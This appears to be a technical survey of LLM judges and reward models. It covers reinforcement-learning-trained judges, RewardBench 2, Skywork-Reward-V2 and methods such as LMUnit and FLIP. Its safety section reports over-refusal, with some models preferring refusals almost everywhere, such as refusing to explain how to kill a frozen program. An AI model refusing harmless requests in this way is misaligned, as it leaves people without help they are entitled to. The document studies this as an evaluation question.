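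Reasoning still helped eight of the 13 on general questions. It raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71.4 to 94.6 per cent on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps with grading quality rather than correctness. On chat answers, the grades from Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 that always reasons first, had a correlation of 0.57 with those from two much larger models, against 0.21 for Phi-4. Laddha and colleagues compared grades for summaries with human grades, and there Phi-4 was slightly ahead, at 0.52 against 0.48.

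### Rewarding the right verdict

A small judge can learn to reason by copying a reasoning model's text, but copying alone has had mixed results. DeepSeek trained versions of Llama on 800,000 examples of R1's reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues found that these versions did slightly worse on JudgeBench than the ordinary Llama models, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for the 70B model, which was right in both orders of the two answers on 53.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 46.9 per cent for ordinary Llama. It used 620 pairs, the combined total of those from GPT-4o and Claude.

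Since 2025, many developers have used reinforcement learning instead. The usual method is GRPO, which also trained several judges described earlier. For each training pair, it works like this:

1. The judge writes several judgments of the pair, say eight, each with its own reasoning and verdict.
2. A program gives each judgment a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The program ignores the reasoning.
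3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

4. It makes every token in a judgment more likely if $A_i$ is positive, and less likely if $A_i$ is negative.

If six of the eight verdicts are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right verdict gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Some developers give a wrong verdict −1 instead of 0, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

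The method needs only answer pairs with reliable labels. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on 22,000 pairs already used to train an earlier judge, EvalPlanner. For 5,000 maths problems, the rejected answer was a model's wrong solution. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot users, a model slightly altered the instruction, and its answer to the altered version became the rejected answer.

J1 was also trained with a stricter reward, which it earns only if its verdict is right in both orders of the answers. Another version of J1 grades answers one at a time from 0 to 10 and earns the reward when the correct answer gets the higher grade. The table gives percentages on JudgeBench for Llama-3.1-8B before and after training. The figures for single verdicts are averages over the two orders, with ties between grades counted as half right.

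| Judge | Single verdicts right | Right in both orders | Reversed or tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, prompted | 54.9 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| J1, pairs shown in one order | 53.9 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| J1, pairs shown in both orders | 57.3 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1, both orders, stricter reward | 58.5 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| Pointwise, prompted | 59.8 | 46.3 | 26.9 |
| J1, pointwise | 61.7 | 57.7 | 8.0 |

J1's training raised scores by up to 13 points under JudgeBench's own rule, but it raised the accuracy of single verdicts by less than four points. At this size, the training mostly made the judge more consistent and less prone to ties, and made it only slightly better at recognising the correct answer.

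The larger J1, built on Llama-3.3-70B, seems to have learned more from training than the 8B model. On the 12,700 pairs of PPE Correctness, each judged once, its accuracy rose from 65.7 to 72.9 per cent, while the 8B model's rose from 54.7 to 59.2. The training method also made a difference, as EvalPlanner, a Llama model of the same size trained with DPO on the same pairs as J1, scored 70.2 per cent.

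### RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to solve reasoning problems itself before judging the answers. The judge first classifies each question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem and then compares the two answers with its own solution. For a chat question, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion. Training starts with about 9,000 examples of reasoning from stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and continues with reinforcement learning (GRPO).

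In one example, a user asks about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A version of RM-R1 trained without the worked examples preferred the answer with the longer list of symptoms. RM-R1 itself gave accuracy a weight of 40 per cent, flagged symptoms in the longer list that aren't typical of the disease, and chose the other answer.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of each part on RewardBench, starting from a prompted Qwen2.5-32B:

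| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| … with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| … and sorting of questions | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| … and worked examples first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning on its own accounts for two thirds of the gain. The researchers also trained the same Qwen model on the same data to give only its verdict, with no reasoning. That judge scored 90.9 on RewardBench, almost as much as RM-R1. It trailed RM-R1 by more on RM-Bench (75.4 against 79.1) and on RMB, another preference test (65.9 against 73.0). This comparison holds the base model and the data constant, so it is better evidence than most that written reasoning helps, although RM-R1 also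 learned from the stronger models' examples.

The starting model also matters a great deal. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of RM-R1 on JudgeBench in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. The 7B version scored 60.3 per cent when it started from an ordinary chat model and 67.7 per cent when it started from a model already trained on R1's reasoning. The 32B version that started from a model trained on R1's reasoning scored 78.4 per cent.

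DeepSeek, the company behind R1, had less success with DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on 1.27 million examples and then used reinforcement learning on 237,000 more. DeepSeek also trained a scalar model of the same size on 237,000 pairs. On PPE Correctness, the scalar model scored 66.7 per cent and DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8. Combining 32 judgments per pair with the help of another model raised DeepSeek-GRM's score to 63.2, still below the scalar model's. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-GRM scored higher than the scalar model, at 86.1 against 81.7.

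### Letting the judge run code

Some checks, such as counting letters, are difficult to do in words. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 uses of the letter O. While reasoning, Qwen3-8B counted 23 Os in the first answer and 20 in the second, then treated 20 as the larger number and wrongly picked the second answer. The true counts were 58 and 60, so both answers had enough Os, but the second contained some lower-case letters.

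The trained judge in this study, TIR-Judge, got the counts right by writing a few lines of Python. A separate program runs the code and adds the output to the judge's reasoning, up to three times per judgment. The reward encourages the judge to use this ability properly:

$$R = R_c \times \left(0.1 + 0.9\,\mathbb{1}[\text{format and code are in order}]\right)$$

Here $R_c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the bracketed term is also 1 or 0. A correct verdict with faulty code gets a reward of only 0.1. On questions about safety or general helpfulness, the judge gets full reward only if it runs no code, which discourages unnecessary code.

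Xu and colleagues trained one version after showing it 10,000 judgments by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another version, TIR-Judge-Zero, had no teacher and alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on its own best judgments. The figures are JudgeBench scores for pairwise judging:

| Judge | From Qwen3-4B | From Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 63.9 | 67.5 |
| Prompted, able to run code | 63.0 | 65.9 |
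| TIR-Judge, with Gemini's examples | 70.5 | 72.6 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 73.7 | 72.0 |

The untrained models did slightly worse when they could run code. Training with code added five to ten points over the prompted base models. A judge trained without code did worse on reasoning and instruction-following than the one trained with it, but slightly better on chat and safety.

A better-chosen prompted model may be able to match these gains. Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge with Qwen's built-in reasoning mode switched off, and that mode alone might have improved the prompted 8B model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted and without running code, scored 75.4 per cent in the same tests, higher than every version of TIR-Judge.

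### CompassJudger-2 and a forty-point gain

The largest improvement over a base model is in *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which reports that training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 23.2 to 63.1 per cent on JudgeBench. The same training raised the 32B model from 59.8 to 65.5 per cent.

CompassJudger-2 doesn't learn from its own attempts as J1 does. A larger Qwen model writes several judgments of each pair, setting out what the user wants, the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, and a verdict. The researchers keep only the judgments that reach the right verdict, a filter called *rejection sampling*. The judge learns to imitate these with the ordinary next-token loss, plus an extra loss on the one token that states the verdict:

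$$L = \max\left(0,\; \gamma - \log p_{\text{right}} + \log p_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the probabilities of the right and wrong verdicts, and $\gamma$ sets how far apart they should be. With $\gamma$ at 1, a judge that puts 0.6 on the right verdict and 0.4 on the wrong one has a loss of about 0.6. At 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is zero and this term stops pushing. The extra loss gives the verdict more weight than the next-token loss would.

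Most of the 7-billion-parameter model's 40-point gain probably came from verdicts that the untrained model reversed or failed to state in the expected form, rather than from better recognition of correct answers. Qian and colleagues tested the same two models, but had them judge each pair once and left out verdicts they couldn't read. Prompted Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.7 per cent and CompassJudger-2-7B scored 63.4. That gain is about six points, the same as for the 32B model.

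### JudgePanel: a discussion inside one model

JudgePanel, from researchers at Amazon, is a single 14-billion-parameter model that writes out a discussion among several imaginary judges. Qian and colleagues made its training data by having a panel of real models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each model first judged the pair alone. If the models disagreed, they discussed it, and if they still disagreed, another model decided.

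One question in the data asks how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours. Both answers gave 16 hours. One panel member preferred the answer with the clearer working, and another pointed out that shirts dry side by side, so both answers were wrong. The final verdict was a tie. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the right verdict and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on them to write the whole discussion by itself.

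They then applied reinforcement learning with four rewards, for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, the choice of whether to hold a discussion, and the format. If most of the imaginary judges start out right and the discussion leads them to a wrong verdict, the judge loses 0.3. As training goes on, the algorithm gives more weight to whichever rewards are furthest below their targets.

Qian and colleagues report the improvement over the prompted base model for RewardBench and RM-Bench, though not for JudgeBench:

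| Training of Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 86.2 | 72.3 |
| Fine-tuned on verdicts only | 87.8 | 76.3 |
| Fine-tuned on one model's reasoning | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| Fine-tuned on panel discussions | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| Panel discussions, then reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 87.5 |

The discussions helped more than the reinforcement learning on both tests, but their reasoning is not always sound. In one of the paper's examples, a panel member changes sides after hearing that a program mishandles negative numbers, although the program does check for them. The program has a different fault, which the discussion also mentions, so the verdict is right for partly wrong reasons. A filter that checks only the verdict lets such reasoning into the training data.

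Debate between separate prompted models has worked poorly for judging correctness. ChatEval, which has two copies of GPT-4o debate the answers, scored 34.0 per cent on JudgeBench, while a single GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard prompt scored 56.6 per cent. Debate also lowered accuracy in every set-up that Laddha and colleagues tried. JudgePanel's advantage may therefore come more from training on successful discussions than from debate itself.

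### Specialised judges and general models

Qian and colleagues also compared earlier specialised judges with general models and concluded that the specialised judges don't consistently do better. The RewardBench scores come from judging each pair once.

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | JudgeBench, judged once | JudgeBench, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 84.5 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
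| Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning | General | 89.9 | 67.1 | 53.0 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | Fine-tuned | 90.5 | 63.1 | 47.7 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Fine-tuned | 90.5 | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | Fine-tuned | 89.2 | 63.4 | 49.7 |
| JudgePanel 14B | Fine-tuned | 91.3 | 74.5 | 68.0 |

The Self-Taught Evaluator, a Llama model that Meta trained on synthetic judgments, beat Llama-3.3-70B by six points on RewardBench but only matched it on JudgeBench. DeepSeek-GRM scored 56.5 per cent on JudgeBench when it judged each pair once, slightly less than a prompted Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama model trained on R1's reasoning, but not as a judge, beat every specialised judge except JudgePanel on single verdicts. Skywork's judge did slightly better than that Llama model when the verdict had to be right with the two answers shown in both orders.

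JudgePanel appears to be a clear exception, but a good part of its lead probably comes from its base model, Qwen3, which is newer than those of the other judges in the table. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a prompted Qwen3-8B scored 67.5 per cent on JudgeBench, although the two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Qian and colleagues also adapted a version of JudgePanel with a few hundred labelled examples resembling each benchmark. It scored 77.9 per cent on JudgeBench, but those examples made the test more in-domain.

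General models have since improved faster than specialised judges. In Li and colleagues' comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1 per cent with only a prompt, judging each pair once. The highest score for any trained judge in these studies was RM-R1's 78.4 per cent, about 15 points lower.

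## RewardBench 2: one right answer among four

JudgeBench covers only knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, so it can't show whether prompting is enough for chat or falls short on safety. The original RewardBench covers both, but the best judges were already scoring close to the maximum. In June 2025 the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench 2, a harder successor with 1,865 prompts in six domains. Leading judges scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

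*RewardBench 2* reports that about 70 per cent of its prompts are questions people typed into chatbots. They come from an unreleased part of WildChat, a project that logs conversations with users' consent, so developers can't have trained on them before the benchmark's launch.

| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain errors, many of them deliberate | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
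| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys an added rule, such as an emoji after every sentence | Break the rule | A program, then people |
| Maths | 183 | Correct | Incorrect | A majority vote among models' solutions, then people |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request, fully or in part | Comply with it | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then people |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question | People checked the method, not every item |
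| Ties | 102 | Several are right, such as any colour of the rainbow | Anything else | People |

### Scoring the answers

In the first five domains, the judge chooses between one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so a prompt in Ties counts almost five times as much as a prompt in Focus.

The Ties score combines two checks. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the best and worst of the right ones. Suppose the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow and a judge gives "red" 8, "green" 5 and "brown" 4. The judge passes the first check but fails the second because "green" is only one point above "brown", while "red" and "green" are three points apart.

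The developers ran each prompted model in two ways. In one, the model read all four answers and picked the best. In the other, it graded each answer separately from 1 to 10, and if the right answer tied for the top grade, the model earned one point divided by the number of tied answers. They published each model's better result.

*RM-OPD* (2026) scores the same data differently. It pairs the right answer with each of the three wrong ones, and a judge must get all three pairs right. A scalar model's result doesn't change, since the right answer wins every pair exactly when it has the highest score. But a pairwise judge that guesses at random on each pair would score 12.5 per cent, instead of the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers.

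### Skywork-Reward-V2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Letter Two's *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a prompted model, was among the leaders at launch. A month later, the Chinese company Skywork released a scalar model with 8 billion parameters that overtook Gemini. The table compares Skywork's model with LMUnit, a large fine-tuned judge, and two prompted models.

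| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, from Llama 3.1 (scalar) | LMUnit 72B (fine-tuned) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | Claude Opus 4 (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
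| Mean | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The comparison between Skywork's trained model and Gemini, a prompted judge, supports only half of the common summary. Gemini leads by 12 points in maths, where prompting was supposed to fall short. Skywork's model leads by nearly nine points in safety, as expected, but also by 18 in Focus, which consists of ordinary requests for information or writing. It missed 8 of the 495 Focus prompts, while Gemini missed about 97. On precise instructions, the two models differ by seven prompts, too few to mean much.

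Gemini's lead in maths does not extend to all prompted judges. Claude Opus 4 scored almost three points below Skywork's model in maths, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.0.

Part of Gemini's deficit elsewhere may come from the 10-point scale. The developers noticed that prompted models often gave several answers the same grade, which a scalar model hardly ever does because its scores have many decimal places. Gemini's 89.8 per cent in maths doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems (164 of the 183 would be 89.6 per cent, and 165 would be 90.2), so it probably includes partial credit for shared top grades. In Ties the coarse scale is an advantage, because a judge that gives every right answer a 10 leaves no gap between them.

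### How the construction may favour one side

Language models supplied the labels in Factuality. GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the developers discarded the roughly 30 per cent of sets where the two models disagreed. This should favour prompted judges, especially Claude, which had picked the right answer in every remaining set. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3 per cent when it judged the finished Factuality sets. The most likely reason is that the prompt changed. Claude was asked to pick the most accurate answer when labelling, but to pick the best answer or grade each one when judging. If so, the prompt could also explain a good part of the gap between Gemini and Skywork's model in Factuality.

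More than half of the Factuality sets include errors that the developers induced with a hidden instruction to make subtle mistakes. Reward models spotted these more easily than natural errors. The developers didn't report whether prompted judges did too.

People checked every maths item, so the labels give neither side an obvious advantage. Gemini's lead fits the pattern from JudgeBench, where reasoning models did best because they could solve the problem themselves. A scalar model has to rely on what its base model can work out without generating any text. Of the scalar models the institute trained, one based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.6 per cent in maths, while one based on Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times larger, scored 69.9.

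The right answer in the Safety subset is always a full or partial refusal. For example, one prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the right answer is to refuse. A judge can only agree with such labels if it shares the policy behind them. A trained judge can learn that policy from preference pairs, but training doesn't guarantee a good score. In *VERA* (2026), further training on JudgeLM's data and human votes from Chatbot Arena, with no safety objective, cut an 8-billion-parameter judge's Safety score from 81.4 to 50.4 per cent. A prompted judge has to guess the policy, and the company that runs the model may also have blocked some of these requests with its own filters.

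The wrong answers in Focus respond to a slightly rewritten question, as in LLMBar. One prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong answer describes the bomb's environmental effects instead. How well a scalar model spots this depends heavily on its training data. The institute trained the same 8-billion-parameter base model on two collections of preference pairs:

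| Training data | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (270,000 pairs, labelled by GPT-4o) | 74.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 |
| Skywork's older collection (80,000 pairs) | 62.9 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 |

The scalar model trained on the Tulu data did worse than prompted Gemini in both Safety and Focus. The advantage from training in these two domains therefore depends on which data is used. Skywork used its older collection as the starting point for the new model.

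### Curating 26 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained their models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and put their effort into the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public collections, and filtered them in two stages. The first stage repeats these steps eight times:

1. Annotators check some of the pairs by hand. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code.
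2. A reward model trained on the data so far predicts the better answer in each checked pair. The researchers then look for unchecked pairs that resemble the ones it got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Several prompted language models label these new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples, and the researchers combine their verdicts.

The number of similar pairs to fetch in the second step depends on the probability $p$ that the reward model gives to the right answer:

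$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Each pair the model gets wrong leads to eight new pairs, each pair it gets right with $p = 0.55$ leads to four, and each it gets right with $p = 0.9$ leads to one. This stage produced about a million pairs.

The second stage involves no people. If the reward model's prediction matches a pair's label, the label stays. Otherwise, the prompted models choose the label. The researchers also trained a second reward model on human-checked pairs alone and used it to filter out labels that conflicted with its predictions. They ended up with 26 million pairs. Some of the labels used to train the scalar model therefore came from prompted judges.

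The human checks seem to have been essential. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of adding data to the same seed model in the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while labels from those who followed the full procedure, with search and other tools, raised it by 3.2. Adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve the seed model's score.

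Many of the discarded pairs had the wrong answer marked as better. Liu and colleagues reversed those labels and trained an experimental version on the enlarged set. It scored 86.5 per cent on RewardBench 2. Its maths score was 83.1, still almost seven points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Skywork's standard model, built on Llama 3.1, also improves on older scalar models on JudgeBench. Liu and colleagues report that it scores 78.6 per cent on the coding pairs, where most of the older models were at chance, and averages 80.0 per cent across the four categories. OpenAI's o3-mini, prompted and at high effort, averages 86.2 per cent. The choice of base model matters, though nobody has explained why. The version built on the newer Qwen3-8B, with the same training data, scores about six points lower on both RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

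### LMUnit: a trained judge that takes criteria

A scalar model can't follow a new rubric, and fine-tuned judges have often ignored one. Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the strengths of both in *LMUnit*. Their judge reads a question, an answer and one written criterion, which they call a *unit test* after the small checks programmers write for their code. Its score for that criterion, $\hat{y}$, is the average of the grades from 0 to 6, weighted by their probabilities.

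LMUnit learns from written judgments, ratings and preference pairs at once by minimising the sum of three losses. The first is the next-token loss of an ordinary fine-tuned judge. The second, the rating loss, is $(y - \hat{y})^2$, where $y$ is the rating in the training data and $\hat{y}$ is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. The third, the preference loss, is the Bradley–Terry loss of a scalar reward model, applied to the scores of the better and worse answers in a pair. For example, if the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, $\hat{y}$ is 4.4. If the rating in the data is 5, the rating loss is 0.36. If this is the better answer in a pair and the worse one gets 3.4, the preference loss is about 0.31.

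The rating loss helped most when small models had to make fine distinctions. On FLASK, which has detailed criteria, it raised the 8-billion-parameter version's correlation with the reference scores from 0.51 to 0.60. Accuracy on the original RewardBench barely changed.

Adding written explanations to the 70-billion-parameter judge's training data raised its RewardBench score from 91.1 to 91.6 per cent when it gave only a score at test time, but the score fell to 83.8 per cent when it wrote an explanation first. Training it to prefer explanations that led to the right score recovered less than two points. The judge's explanations imitate a teacher model's, and as with several earlier judges, learning to write like an evaluator didn't make its verdicts more accurate.

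On RewardBench, broad tests for qualities such as accuracy and safety worked better than tests written for each question, especially on the harder pairs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call writing good question-specific tests an open problem.

On RewardBench 2, LMUnit built on Llama 3.1 70B scores 80.5 per cent, against 76.1 for the institute's scalar model from the same base. LMUnit leads in all six domains, most clearly in Focus (97.0 against 86.5). The two models were trained on different data, so the lead may not come from the method.

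### Guessing the question from the answer

Small models are poor judges when prompted in the usual way. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, avoid asking for a verdict at all. Their method, FLIP, gives the model only the answer and asks what instruction most plausibly produced it. The score is the word overlap between this guess and the real instruction:

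$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the guess} + \text{words in the instruction}}$$

Suppose the instruction is "Explain how bees make honey". The model might predict "Describe how bees make honey" from a good answer. That prediction shares four words with the instruction and scores 8/10, or 0.8. The model might predict "List the health benefits of honey" from an answer about honey's uses. That shares one word with the instruction and scores 2/11, or 0.18.

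Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters. They left out Safety because its right answers don't follow the instruction, and Ties because its one-word answers contain too little information about the question.

| Method, average of 13 models | Focus | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade each answer | 19.5 | 16.4 | 12.2 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
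| Rank all four | 27.3 | 19.5 | 18.0 | 19.1 | 21.0 |
| Compare in pairs | 24.2 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| FLIP | 59.6 | 27.9 | 23.3 | 27.2 | 34.5 |

FLIP is far better in Focus, where the wrong answers respond to a different question and so lead to a different guess. In the other three domains it stays within three points of chance (25 per cent). This is expected because a maths problem can be inferred as easily from a wrong solution as from a right one.

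The ordinary judging methods could probably have done better, since many of their scores are well below chance. Qwen3-8B got only 3.6 per cent of the maths items right when it ranked the four answers, which suggests most of its verdicts were missing or unreadable. Wang and colleagues limited every method to 512 tokens, which may have cut off the judges before they reached a verdict. In a 2026 experiment with a much higher limit, the same model averaged about 54 per cent on these four domains with a plain prompt, compared with 39.7 for FLIP. FLIP looks more useful for the smallest models. A Gemma model with 270 million parameters reached 50.7 per cent in Focus with FLIP, and no more than 15.3 with ordinary judging.

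### Evaluation guidance learned from 100 cases

The experiment with the higher limit comes from Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*. They improve a prompted judge by writing better instructions for it, without changing its weights. For each domain, they take 100 labelled cases from the benchmark and proceed as follows:

1. The judge evaluates the cases with a plain prompt.
2. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the judgments alongside the right answers and writes five different procedures for judging this kind of case.
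3. The researchers test each procedure on the 100 cases, keep the best two, and merge them to make a third.
4. DeepSeek adds specific principles to each, based on the remaining mistakes, and the version that does best on the 100 cases goes into the judge's prompt for good.

The guidance for Factuality tells the judge to check every claim first and to reject any answer with an invented detail if another answer has none. For example, the short answer "cocoa beans" to a question about chocolate's main ingredient beats a long essay that adds coconut oil. The guidance also warns against treating a safe refusal as evasive.

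Yue and colleagues left out Ties and tested on the remaining cases in the other five domains. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B rose from 57.0 to 70.5 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 68.3 to 86.8. Because Skywork trained a scalar model from Qwen3-8B, this base model can be compared across methods:

| Qwen3-8B | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
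| Plain prompt | 52.2 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 | 57.0 |
| Plain prompt, reasoning on | 57.6 | 46.7 | 85.1 | 65.6 | 82.9 | 67.6 |
| Learned guidance | 64.3 | 42.8 | 71.5 | 93.3 | 80.5 | 70.5 |
| Learned guidance, reasoning on | 69.1 | 47.2 | 84.7 | 94.9 | 87.0 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 79.5 |

With reasoning alone, the prompted model beats the scalar model in maths. Guidance alone closes almost all of the gap in Safety, which supports the view that the prompted judge mainly lacked the policy behind the labels. Neither is enough in Factuality and Focus, where the scalar model stays about 10 points ahead. The scalar model's scores cover the full benchmark, while the other scores cover only the held-out part. That part has just 83 maths problems and 60 precise instructions, so small differences in those columns mean little.

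The guidance uses 500 labelled cases from the benchmark itself, so the method isn't strictly training-free, and the test is in-domain for the guided judge, as it usually is for a fine-tuned one. The guidance also transfers poorly between some domains. Guidance learned on Focus cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy in Factuality from 52 to 41 per cent. Guidance learned with one model does carry over to others, and DeepSeek did just as well with the text developed for Qwen3-8B.

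Having the judge write its own rubric for each question is less effective and can lower scores. It cut Qwen3-8B's average from 57.0 to 50.6 per cent and its Safety score from 69.6 to 41.1. Yue and colleagues attribute the drop to writing rubrics from the question alone, before the judge has seen how the answers differ. In a sample of failures, the most common faults were missing criteria and rigid criteria that didn't fit the answers.

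### Scores from 2026

Yue and colleagues' June 2026 results include newer open models and again exclude the Ties domain. On the same five domains, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.2 per cent, Skywork's standard model built on Llama 3.1 averages 84.7, and its experimental version averages 87.1.

| Prompted model | Plain prompt | Learned guidance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.2 | 85.4 |
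| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.8 | 88.4 |

With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-27B scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025, but three points lower than Skywork's standard model. With guidance, it outscores both of Skywork's models. Its Safety score rises from 82.5 to 98.2 per cent, and its maths score from 85.9 to 92.0.

Comparisons with the leading closed models are out of date. In October 2026, *VERA* still used the published 2025 scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 as baselines. Those models are at least a generation behind GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on JudgeBench, so the best prompted judges can probably now do better than the 2025 table shows, at least in maths.

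## Safety: judging refusals and harmful content

Safety scores cover two tasks: judging whether a model should have refused a request, and judging whether a piece of text is harmful. A chatbot that won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program has written nothing harmful, but it should have answered. A response can also start like a refusal, with an apology, and then give dangerous instructions anyway. At judging refusals, the leading scalar model of 2024 beat most prompted models, but GPT-4o matched it with a suitable prompt. At judging harmful text, prompted GPT-4 was well ahead of the fine-tuned judges of 2023.

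### Requests that only look dangerous

RewardBench's Safety category tests the first task. Its 740 pairs set a refusal against an answer that complies, in five subsets:

| Subset | Pairs | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, dangerous | 100 | Refuses |
| Refusals, offensive | 100 | Refuses |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | Refuses |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | Answers a harmless request that contains an alarming word |
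| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | Refuses |

A judge that always chose the refusal would get 490 pairs right, or 66 per cent, while one that never chose it would get 34 per cent. The category therefore penalises excessive compliance more than excessive caution, so the subset scores are more informative than the total.

Lambert and colleagues found from those scores that some models prefer refusals only where appropriate, some prefer them almost everywhere, and some prefer compliance almost everywhere.

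| Model | Pattern | Dangerous | Offensive | XSTest, refuse | XSTest, respond | Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | Balanced | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Refuses | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 | 90.4 |
| Beaver-7B, cost model | Refuses | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 35.2 | 76.5 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Complies | 25.0 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 92.4 | 25.7 |
| Beaver-7B, reward model | Complies | 3.0 | 28.0 | 15.6 | 78.8 | 19.1 |

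The two Beaver models are scalar models from the same project. Its developers trained one to penalise harm and the other to reward helpfulness, and the models' Safety scores differ accordingly. The helpfulness model's low score isn't necessarily a defect because, as Lambert and colleagues point out, some developers leave safety to a separate filter.

Qwen1.5 and Zephyr are chat models trained with DPO. Such a model can double as a reward model without further training. Its score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

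$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from the model it started as, and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is high if training made the answer more likely.

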